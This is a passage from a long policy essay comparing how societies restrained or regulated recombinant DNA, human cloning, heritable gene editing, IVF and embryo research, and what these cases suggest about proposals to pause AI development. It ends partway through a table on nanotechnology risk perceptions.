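The organisers also excluded biological weapons from the discussion. David Baltimore, who spoke for them, told participants that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to discuss that use. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers left that out, and Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether the issue was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry.

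According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had already launched a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. The programme continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed and which came into force a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised the conference, while states made the treaty. A sentence in the Asilomar statement would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, but people who cite the 1974 pause as a success should say that it covered researchers who wanted to publish their results.

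### How fast the rules were relaxed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted Asilomar's draft as interim rules on the day the conference ended. Its full guidelines, issued in July 1976, assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Researchers who took federal money had to follow the guidelines, and private companies mostly did so voluntarily. Congress considered sixteen bills to regulate the research and passed none of them.

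Cook-Deegan counts two known violations. The first happened in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco, where Axel Ullrich cloned the gene for rat insulin. An NIH committee had approved the vector he used, the piece of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria, but the NIH's director had not yet certified it. Ullrich apparently did not know the difference when he began. He later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified vector that was less safe. In May the heads of the laboratory announced the cloning without mentioning the violation, which a *Science* reporter revealed in September.

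Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, knowingly broke the rules in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He lost several grants and his post as department head.

Two violations are very few for such a competitive field, but there may have been others that were never discovered. One of the two became known only because a journalist reported it, and two decades later a federal judge in a patent case questioned the official investigations into it.

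The rules were strict for only a short time. In December 1978, less than two and a half years after issuing the guidelines, the NIH revised them to put the burden of proof on people who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Donald Fredrickson, who led the revision as NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that someone celebrated by sending the US health secretary a telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, that announced "Habemus regimen recombinatum". Over the next few years the agency exempted more types of experiment and delegated more of the administration, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

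Molecular biologists supplied most of the expert advice on how dangerous recombinant DNA research was, and they stood to gain from looser rules. That was a reason to be suspicious of their advice, but experience seems to have supported it. According to the National Library of Medicine, researchers found within a few years that the dangers were minimal.

### The Cambridge review board

The people who might have caught something from an escaped bacterium had no vote at Asilomar, but they got one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory there for recombinant DNA, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted the research out of the city. The council held its first public hearing on 23 June 1976. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, high school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land".

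At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It also asked for an advisory board. The city manager chose local residents for the board. He had decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he expected it to produce hostile camps, according to a memorandum by the City of Cambridge (1976). The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research, Cambridge Day writes. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

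In December the board unanimously recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines and some further local conditions, but that Cambridge ban the most dangerous class of experiments. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, in the Harvard student newspaper, the council extended the moratorium twice while it waited and deliberated, the second time by 30 days.

In February 1977 the council made the recommendations law. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban and lost. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, he then voted with the other eight councillors for the board's version but filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed the research. One councillor argued that a ban would only move the work to the neighbouring town of Belmont, where "they'll do it in their basements".

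The process took under eight months. People agreed less than the unanimous vote suggests, as Vellucci's affidavit shows, but the rule has lasted. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires everyone who uses recombinant DNA in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, including any later amendments, so the city's law relaxed automatically whenever the federal rules did. A fixed list of forbidden experiments would probably have been embarrassingly out of date by 1980.

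### Human cloning: a narrow agreement and a wider dispute

After Dolly the sheep was cloned, President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise him. In June 1997 the commission concluded that trying to create a child by nuclear transfer was, at that time, morally unacceptable. The members all agreed on one reason, that the technique was too dangerous. They did not agree on deeper objections, such as harm to a cloned child's sense of identity, and asked for more public discussion. They recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

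Cook-Deegan had advised the commission to be careful with the word "moratorium", which he wrote can mean a real pause or "a ban I don't want to call a ban". In 1974 Congress had halted some research on fetuses until a commission could report, and restrictions on federal funding then persisted for most of the next 23 years. Private clinics carried on without federal oversight. The recombinant DNA pause could end because experiments could show whether altered bacteria were dangerous, but the dispute over fetal research concerned the moral standing of a fetus, which experiments could not settle.

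The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, acted faster than Congress. On 12 January 1998, it opened for signature a protocol that forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol came into force in 2001 but binds only the countries that ratify it. Britain and Germany never signed it, although their own laws forbid cloning people.

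In Britain, the wording of an earlier law nearly left cloned embryos unregulated. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 described an embryo as the result of fertilisation, which cloning by nuclear transfer does not involve. An anti-abortion group took the government to court, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made placing such an embryo in a woman punishable by up to ten years in prison. A higher court soon overturned the ruling, and in 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency law with a broader one. This suggests that legislatures can act very quickly when hardly anyone defends the practice they are banning.

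The US Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. The House approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but both bills would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, and the Senate would not pass them. Many opponents would have accepted a ban on cloned babies alone. The public was also more divided over research than over cloned babies. In January 2003, Gallup found that 59% of Americans wanted human cloning banned, 34% wanted it allowed for research, and only 4% wanted no ban. In another poll that month, 86% said cloning intended to result in a birth should be illegal. Some states passed their own bans, and the FDA claimed authority over any attempt to clone a person.

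The same dispute divided countries at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, but other countries, including the United States, wanted it to cover cloning for research too. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asked states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. As with the EU's attempt to ban food from clones, disagreement about a wider rule prevented countries from agreeing on a binding narrow one.

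### Twenty-five years of opinion on cloning people

Americans have rejected human cloning more consistently than animal cloning. In 2001, 7% told Gallup that cloning humans was morally acceptable. That share rose slowly to 16% in 2018 and fell to 9% in 2026. The share who called it morally wrong never went below 81% and was 86% in 2026.

As with animals, opinion depended on the purpose. In Gallup polls in the early 2000s, 90% opposed cloning designed to result in the birth of a human being, 61% opposed cloning human embryos for medical research, and 44% opposed cloning adults' cells for research. In debates in Congress and at the United Nations, speakers often called all three "cloning".

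The polls show that decades of discussion did not make cloning people acceptable, but we cannot tell from them what people would think after meeting a healthy cloned child.

### Gene-edited babies

Most governments that considered heritable gene editing also restricted it long before anyone could do it. Cook-Deegan found in 1997 that every country that had explicitly addressed it had restricted it. Germany made it a crime, and Britain barred its licensing authority from permitting it. The American committee that oversaw the recombinant DNA guidelines said only that it would not consider proposals "at present".

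A 1995 proposal shows why the difference mattered. Some diseases come from faulty mitochondria, small structures in the egg that carry a few genes of their own. Under the proposal, doctors would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into another woman's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilise it. Daughters born this way would pass the change on, so the method was probably a crime in Germany, even though lawmakers had been thinking of something quite different. The American committee could have changed its policy by announcing a new one. Britain legalised a version of the technique in 2015, after a vote in Parliament.

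By then the main concern was CRISPR, a gene-editing method that made precise changes to DNA much easier. In December 2015 scientists met in Washington for an international summit organised by the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China. The organisers said in a statement, which had no legal force, that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until safety problems had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. There was no agreed way to measure that consensus, and the same is true of the Future of Life Institute's "strong public buy-in".

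In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene so they would resist HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of infected fathers. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice, and he served three years in prison, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts. China later amended its criminal law to ban implanting edited or cloned human embryos.

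A specific ban might have deterred He, but his case also shows that an international statement can do little to stop one determined person with the right equipment. His punishment probably discouraged later attempts, but it could not undo the edits.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. They suggested that no country permit any clinical use for about five years. After that, each country could decide for itself if it gave public notice, consulted others and found broad agreement among its own people. In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

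Investors, however, were funding embryo editing. According to Undark (2026), reports in 2025 indicated that three American companies, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, wanted to edit embryos. Fortune (2025) reported that Preventive had raised $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The founders of Preventive and Manhattan Genomics spoke about preventing inherited disease. The head of Bootstrap Bio told Michigan Public (2025) that he also wanted to expand people's idea of what biotechnology is good for.

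American law allows companies to do laboratory research on embryo editing with private money, but it forbids the FDA to accept applications to edit embryos for use in patients, so no company can legally run a trial in the United States. Bootstrap Bio planned trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it might have avoided American rules, according to the Jewish World Review.

By April 2026 both Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics had closed because of money problems and internal conflict, *Wired* reported in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. New companies often fail for these reasons, so the closures do not show that public opinion prevailed, although a firm that cannot legally test its product must find it harder to raise money. The founder of Manhattan Genomics soon started another embryo-editing company, according to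 the Center's *Q&A*.

| Test | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Broad among the biologists consulted, with critics mostly absent | Overwhelming in US polls against cloned babies; none on cloned embryos for research | Wide opposition to use now, but no accepted way to measure consensus |
| Binding rule | Conditions on federal grants, and law in some cities | Law in many countries; no US federal ban | Bans in many countries; in the US, the regulator cannot approve a trial |
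| Compliance | No known violation of the pause; two of the guidelines | No proven birth | Three known births |
| Durability | Relaxed within three years, as planned | Has lasted since the late 1990s against weak demand | Uncertain while investors look for ways around it |

### Why there is no known cloned child

Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, claimed one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Supporters of early decisions tend to credit the bans for the lack of a confirmed case. Other explanations are possible, and the three gene-edited children help to test them, because heritable editing faced similar laws and condemnation.

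Law alone cannot explain why there are no known cloned babies. The United States has no federal ban on human cloning, many countries had no rule at all in the first years after Dolly, and a wealthy customer could have travelled to one of them. Professional norms are not a full explanation either. They work well on scientists who want grants and respectable colleagues, but they fail if even one person ignores them, as Cline and He both did. A few fertility doctors also announced plans to clone people, and in 2009 one of them, Panayiotis Zavos, claimed to have placed cloned embryos in several women without achieving a lasting pregnancy. Nobody verified his claim. If it was true, he went ahead despite law and professional disapproval, and failed for biological reasons.

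Moral agreement alone explains even less. Of the 20 behaviours on Gallup's list, Americans most widely consider human cloning and extramarital affairs wrong, yet many people have affairs. Disapproval has not ended pet cloning either. Moral agreement works mainly by making laws easy to pass and violators easy to punish.

Technical difficulty fits the evidence better. Scientists first described CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012, and within six years He Jiankui had used it on embryos that became children. By contrast, scientists did not report monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until 2018, and the two healthy infants came from a fetus's cells, not an adult's. To clone a child, a doctor would need many donated eggs and many women willing to risk miscarriages or a seriously ill baby.

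Demand has probably been weak too. Cook-Deegan found it hard in 1997 to imagine any urgent medical reason to clone a person, and thought a moratorium might serve mainly "to thwart an egocentric billionaire". Most infertile couples want a child rather than a copy of somebody, and they can use IVF or a donor. Some grieving parents might want a copy of a child who had died, just as some owners want copies of their pets. But He Jiankui's experiment had little medical purpose either, so ambition can sometimes lead a scientist to go ahead without much demand from patients.

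Technical difficulty and weak demand therefore seem to explain more than the bans do, but the bans have helped to keep the technique difficult. Breeders improved animal cloning by practising on thousands of animals and accepting the deaths. Nobody can improve human cloning that way without repeatedly doing what the law forbids and most people condemn. The bans would first be seriously tested if work on monkeys made the technique safe.

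### From past restraint to AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter listed human cloning and changes to the human germline (heritable DNA) among the technologies that society had already paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has argued in interviews that biologists held back from cloning people because they judged it too risky, even though it could have made a great deal of money, and that AI developers could hold back too.

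The example is weaker than he suggests. Nobody has shown that cloning people would have been very profitable, and most of the money in cloning has come from breeding animals. Asilomar did not decide the matter either, since its participants discussed laboratory safety. They allowed most of their research to continue, and the biotechnology industry grew out of it.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built surprisingly many promising technologies, often ones that observers at the time thought inevitable. He defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. The cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can,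 but they are less useful for estimating how often deliberate restraint succeeds, because such a list can easily include inventions that were too expensive or did not work well. Human cloning may partly be one of these.

Critics reply that hardly anybody needs a cloned child, whereas companies, armies and hundreds of millions of users want more capable AI. Countries also give up no military or economic advantage by banning human cloning, but a government that restrains AI may fear that a rival will overtake it.

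Recombinant DNA partly answers this reply. Laboratories were competing fiercely to clone valuable genes, yet they obeyed the pause and mostly obeyed the guidelines. But the pause lasted only seven months and ended with permission to continue. Cook-Deegan compares it to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, which is much easier than accepting a permanent limit on their engines. He thought scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. Restraint can also fail when a military wants the technology. The Soviet weapons programme used recombinant DNA in the same years, and a treaty did not stop it.

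These precedents therefore support some proposals for AI better than others. A short pause with a review date, like the waiting periods Amodei suggested, resembles what the biologists did in 1974, although their rivals were other laboratories rather than hostile states. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to withstand strong demand for decades, and none of the three cases shows a ban doing that. It would also lack a protection that the ban on cloning people has had, because developers can bring AI closer to superintelligence by improving legal, popular products, without doing anything that most of their customers would recognise as forbidden.

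## IVF and embryo research: how opinion and rules changed after arrival

The history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can show what happens to an early judgement when a disputed technology succeeds and many people want it, unlike that of human cloning, which few people wanted and which never worked well. Doctors take eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them with sperm in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in her womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978.

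Polls only partly support the claim, often made by writers, that public horror at IVF turned into acceptance when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978. Britain did not pass a law on IVF until 1990. The regulator set up by that law has since ruled on techniques that hardly anyone was discussing in 1978.

### Nine years of warning

The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe first got fertilised human eggs to develop outside the body in 1969, according to the University of Cambridge's *The first ‘test-tube baby’*. Politicians therefore had nine years before the first birth. During that time, the American bioethicist Leon Kass warned of a slippery slope towards growing babies entirely in laboratories, and radical feminists feared that men would use the technique to control reproduction.

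Most people heard little of this. In 1978 the sociologist Bernard Barber told a US government panel, the Ethics Advisory Board, that the concern had stayed among "small and knowledgeable elites". Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal that also reached general readers, had published no article on human IVF in its eight years. Barber thought the excitement over the birth was "enormously educational", but regretted that it took a sensation to get the public's attention. His statement is in the appendix to the Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979).

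The United States had by then stopped most of its own research without a public decision. A 1975 order barred the federal health department from funding IVF experiments unless a national ethics board approved them, but the department did not form the board until January 1978, according to Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby*. Because there was no board to approve funding in the meantime, almost all American research with human eggs ceased.

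### What the polls asked

The American columnist Ronald Bailey reports that most Americans in a 1969 Harris poll thought making babies through IVF was "against God's will". He argues that revulsion quickly gave way to approval once Edwards and Steptoe's work led to the birth of a healthy girl.

Gallup interviewed American adults from 4 to 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth, and 93% had heard of the baby. The interviewers explained the operation and then read out one argument on each side: "Some people oppose this kind of operation because they feel it is 'not natural'", while others favour it because "it would allow a husband and wife to have a child" they could not otherwise have. Asked which view was closer to their own, 60% chose the second and 27% the first. (Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, a later account by the same company, gives 28%.)

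The 1969 and 1978 results come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure how much opinion changed. The 1969 question concerned God's will and a technique that had not yet produced a child. The 1978 question described a married couple's operation and gave a stronger argument for it than against it, without mentioning discarded embryos or possible birth defects. Someone could have thought IVF was against God's will and still sympathised with the couple. Even among people who had been to church in the previous week, 51% favoured the operation.

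The Harris organisation polled 1,501 American women over almost the same days and asked more detailed questions. The table compares both 1978 polls with a 2024 Gallup poll.

| Date and people asked | Question, in short | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978, adults | Favour or oppose the operation | 60 | 27 |
| August 1978, adults | Would have it if otherwise unable to have a child | 53 | 36 |
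| August 1978, women | Approve of the procedure | 52 | 24 |
| August 1978, women | Allow it now (for), or prohibit it until further tests on birth defects (against) | 24 | 63 |
| August 1978, women | Spend federal money on further research | 42 | 50 |
| August 1978, women | Let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one | 45 | 40 |
| May 2024, adults | IVF is morally acceptable | 82 | 10 |
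| May 2024, adults | Destroying frozen IVF embryos is morally acceptable | 49 | 43 |

In the Harris poll, 85% of the women said IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 21% would have offered it to unmarried couples living together. A politician could have cited the 85% to support legalising IVF at once, or the 63% from the same women to support a moratorium. Gallup introduced its results by writing that most Americans would approve of federal funding for IVF research, but its published questions did not mention funding, and half the women in the Harris poll opposed it.

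### What changed people's minds

According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise*, public opinion on IVF did not turn around, because people greeted the birth with fascination and approval. The Center says this partly to counter the argument that people will get used to cloning and "designer babies" too. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* similarly concludes that the alarm in the media did not represent public opinion. Both are right that a majority approved within two weeks of the birth, but neither can show what most people would have said in, for example, June 1978, when they had heard little about IVF and no healthy baby had yet been born from it.

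The baby's health probably helped win approval, but it cannot have settled the question of safety, since most of the women Harris polled still wanted more tests on birth defects. Understanding the operation may also have helped. In the Gallup poll, 75% of those who could explain it favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not. However, people with a college education were more likely both to understand IVF and to approve of it, so understanding alone may not have changed many minds.

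Familiarity cannot explain opinions formed in under two weeks, but it could explain some of the later rise in support. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF to help infertile married couples grew from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Over those twenty years people also saw that most of the children were healthy, which gave them a reason to approve of IVF beyond familiarity.

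American opinion on embryos seems to have hardly changed. In 1978, women split 45% to 40% over discarding spare embryos, and in 2024, adults split 49% to 43% over destroying frozen ones, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. The comparison is rough because the earlier question was about what doctors should be allowed to do and the later one was about morality. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of American adults favored a ban on destroying IVF embryos, about a third opposed one, and four in ten took neither side.

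People could learn from experience whether IVF produced healthy children, but not whether a newly fertilised egg has a right to life. Many came to accept IVF without agreeing about the embryos it uses, just as the moral argument about cloning remained unresolved after cloned meat was proved safe. Governments therefore had to find a rule for embryos that people with incompatible beliefs could tolerate.

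### Why fourteen days

The US Ethics Advisory Board was the first to propose a 14-day limit on embryo research. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that the board's thirteen members, after hearings around the country, concluded in 1979 that IVF research was ethically acceptable. The board also cautiously supported research on embryos, provided that researchers did not keep them alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The government let the board lapse in 1980 and never put its proposals into effect.

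Britain appointed its own committee in 1982, under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members knew that no answer about the embryo would satisfy everyone. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes the range of views. Some people think an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, so destroying it for research is wrong from the start. Others think it is just a collection of cells that needs no special protection. Many hold a view in between, that an embryo gains moral status gradually as it develops, but this view does not determine which day a legislator should set as the limit for research.

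Warnock's committee declined to say when human life begins. Its 1984 report called answers to such questions "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" (quoted in *The beginning of becoming a human*). The committee instead asked how people ought to treat an embryo, and recommended the same 14-day limit.

Its scientific reasons relied heavily on advice from the embryologist Anne McLaren, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*. The primitive streak, a faint line of cells from which the body begins to take shape, appears at about that time. Before then an embryo can still split into twins or fuse with another to form one child, so it is hard to claim that a ten-day-old embryo is already one particular person. The streak also comes before any nervous system, so an embryo at this stage cannot feel pain.

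These facts make day 14 a sensible limit, but they do not establish that it is exactly the right one morally. Someone who believes that every human life deserves protection may think it irrelevant that the embryo could still split into twins, while someone who cares only about pain could allow research for several more weeks. Three of the committee's sixteen members did not accept the limit because they opposed all research on embryos.

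A limit set in days had practical advantages, however. Scientists and inspectors can count days without agreeing on what an embryo is. The limit also barely restricted researchers, since keeping embryos alive outside the body was still difficult and 14 days "seemed like more than enough time" (*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*). It gave opponents of research a legal limit and gave scientists permission for the work they were able to do.

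### From the report to the 1990 Act

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Doctors and scientists then set up a voluntary body to license the research while the government prepared its own bill. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. A few days earlier, London doctors had reported the first pregnancies from IVF embryos checked for inherited disease.

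The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, eight years after the government appointed Warnock's committee and six years after the committee reported. By then thousands of families had children born through IVF.

The two votes show that delay changed the outcome. A faster Parliament would probably have banned embryo research in 1985, and British doctors would have found it much harder to develop tests for inherited disease. Supporters of adapting can reasonably say that members of Parliament learned something in those five years. Critics can point out that scientists and patients' groups also had that time to organise a campaign, which is the power problem Collingridge described. Both things happened, and the votes alone cannot show which mattered more.

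The Act made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses every IVF clinic and each research project that uses human embryos. At least half of the Authority's members, including its chair, must come from outside medicine and embryo research, so researchers have less control over it than molecular biologists had over the Asilomar conference.

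The licensing system has handled techniques its drafters did not know about. In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan asked permission to use the gene-editing method CRISPR in embryo research, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate*. The Act already allowed research within the 14-day limit and prohibited placing the edited embryos in a womb. The Authority approved the project in early 2016 without Parliament having to pass a new law.

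### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, was a harder case because its purpose was to produce children. In the version British doctors have used, they fertilise both women's eggs, then move the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg to the donor's.

The 1990 Act did not permit this treatment, but Parliament amended the Act in 2008 so that ministers could allow the treatment through regulations if both houses agreed. The Authority had a panel of scientists review the evidence three times between 2011 and 2014. The panel found nothing to suggest that the method was unsafe, but asked for more experiments. The Authority also ran a public consultation with workshops, a survey and an open questionnaire, and told ministers in 2013 that it had found broad support.

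In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Clinics still needed a licence from the Authority, which agreed to consider applications in December 2016, after a fourth scientific review, and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. It also has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children, all healthy. Some had faulty mitochondria at levels the doctors thought were too low to cause disease, but nobody will know the long-term effects for many years.

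Here Britain decided before the technology arrived, as Parliament voted before any clinic had shown that the treatment worked. The detailed report of the births came ten years after the vote. Patients had reason to want a faster process, since some were running out of time to have children.

The United States took almost the opposite course. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to its annual budget that stops the FDA from considering trials of heritable gene editing or mitochondrial donation, and it has renewed the clause since. In February 2016 an expert committee that the FDA had asked for advice concluded that cautious trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical, at first using only male embryos, because men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. The clause prevented the agency from acting on the advice. That year a New York doctor announced that a boy had been born through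 the procedure, part of which the doctor had carried out in Mexico.

A temporary ban can give legislators time to study a question, but the American clause also stops the regulator from examining any proposed trial. The clause resembles the 1975 order on IVF, under which research had to wait for a board that did not exist. Opponents of heritable changes can defend the clause because a regulator that reviews applications will probably approve one eventually, but Congress has never held a separate vote on mitochondrial donation.

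### When scientists reached the limit

Scientists had no reason to break the 14-day limit until they could keep embryos alive that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reported that they had grown human embryos for almost two weeks, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. Both stopped at or before the limit. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team was following only an international norm, so its decision is better evidence that scientists had accepted the rule.

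The experiments also gave scientists a reason to want a later limit. The main parts of the body start to form in the third and fourth weeks, when some birth defects and miscarriages begin, and researchers have very few embryos of that age to study. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped recommending a complete ban on research past 14 days. In late 2024 the Authority proposed extending Britain's limit to 28 days, a change only Parliament can make.

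At the end of 2026 the 14-day limit was still law, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, was reviewing it. For the review, members of the public listened to short fictional scenes about three possible approaches. In one, a Christian father and his daughter disagree about embryo research. In another, a woman discusses new work on repeated miscarriage with her aunt, who is a doctor. The scenes are available online in the Council's *Public dialogue*.

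Opponents of a change can fairly ask whether a limit that moves as soon as scientists reach it was ever a limit. Supporters can answer that the committee chose day 14 partly because nobody then needed longer, and that a compromise should change when its drawbacks change. The limit is weak because Warnock's committee agreed on it without basing it on a shared view of the embryo, which leaves no shared principle for judging whether 28 days would be too many. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* therefore calls for broad public discussion before anyone changes the limit.

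### How well the British arrangement has worked

Admirers of the arrangement usually mention its clear line, its permanent regulator and its case-by-case decisions. These features let Parliament set the outer limits and leave the details to a body that can keep up with the science. Scientists and opponents of embryo research both know what is allowed, and that scientists cannot quietly go beyond it.

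The most common complaint is about consultation. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that Warnock's committee considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and 695 letters and submissions from the public, but never published this material or explained how it affected the recommendations. The two-week limit may still have been a good compromise, but outsiders can't check whether the public's letters affected it.

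Critics made a similar complaint about mitochondrial donation. When the government consulted on draft regulations in 2014, more respondents opposed the treatment than supported it, and ministers went ahead. Ministers also said the treatment was not genetic modification, using a definition that covered only the DNA in the nucleus. The respondents were not a representative sample, and campaign groups had encouraged their supporters to write in, so ministers had a reason not to count the replies as votes. But asking for opinions and then discounting most of them naturally made the government look as if it had already decided.

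The regulator's powers have also become outdated. On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the law on fertility treatment was still adequate. More than 52,000 patients a year have IVF in Britain and 70% of them pay privately, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. Clinics sell many of these patients expensive extras that may not work. The Authority has rated the extras on a five-point scale since 2023, but it has limited power to stop their sale because the 1990 Act has no explicit principle of protecting patients. Legislators in the 1980s had argued mostly about embryos and much less about what clinics might sell to patients.

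| Test | IVF treatment in Britain | Embryo research in Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Broad acceptance of treatment for infertile couples | None on the embryo's moral status, but enough to keep a limit | Broad on IVF, divided on embryos |
| Binding rule | Every clinic needs a licence | Every project needs a licence; passing 14 days is a crime | No national licensing system for IVF; a budget clause blocks trials of mitochondrial donation |
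| Compliance | Good on licences, with weak control over extras | No known breach, though hardly tested before 2016 | Scientists respected the 14-day norm in 2016; one doctor took mitochondrial donation abroad |
| Durability | Has lasted since 1990, with amendments | Has lasted since 1990, but under pressure | Congress has to renew the clause every year |

IVF treatment in Britain comes closer to passing all four tests than any form of cloning or gene editing, and its rule has lasted despite strong demand. But the rule came long after the technology. Britain settled the question of IVF partly because people could see the children born through it, which was evidence no committee could have provided in 1970.

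A law and a regulator already existed when scientists proposed mitochondrial donation and longer embryo culture, so Parliament could debate one narrow change at a time without first designing an institution. This worked because both techniques used human embryos, which the Act already covered, and because scientists needed a licence to begin.

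## Whether public deliberation brings agreement

IVF won acceptance partly because the children born through it were healthy. A society that tries to decide before a technology arrives has no such experience to go on, so it needs another route to agreement. One common proposal is public deliberation, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgement. Deliberation may make people's opinions better informed without making them more alike. Even if all the participants agree, their judgement has no effect unless somebody with power acts on it.

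### The information-deficit assumption

After Dolly the sheep was born, some commentators blamed public alarm about cloning on ignorance. In *Dolly, Cloning, and the Public Misunderstanding of Science* (1998), Klotzko complained that most people relied on journalists to learn about science and mostly got sound bites. She mentioned a blind father who begged Ian Wilmut to clone him a new pair of eyes, and people who feared armies of drones. Like the editorial in The Independent, she wanted better science teaching, starting in childhood.

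Her complaint was reasonable, because nobody can judge cloning well while believing that it produces armies. A stronger claim is that people disagree with official positions simply because they don't know the technical facts. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, call this the deficit model. If it were right, teaching people about a technology would lead most of them to agree with the experts.

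Polls on nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed to support the deficit model. In a survey of about 1,500 Americans in December 2006, 81% of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with only 47% of the others. This gap made it seem that the others would become more favourable as they learned more.

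*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested that conclusion with an experiment. The people in the survey had read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. A separate group of about 350 read the same definition and two more paragraphs. One paragraph listed possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy. The other listed possible dangers, such as harmful particles in the air and invisible monitoring devices. Both groups then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale.

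The researchers had also measured people's values on two scales. One separated "individualists", who preferred to leave markets and private choices alone, from "communitarians", who were more suspicious of self-interest and business. The other separated people comfortable with social hierarchy from egalitarians. In the table, a higher score means a more favourable view of nanotechnology.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
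|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
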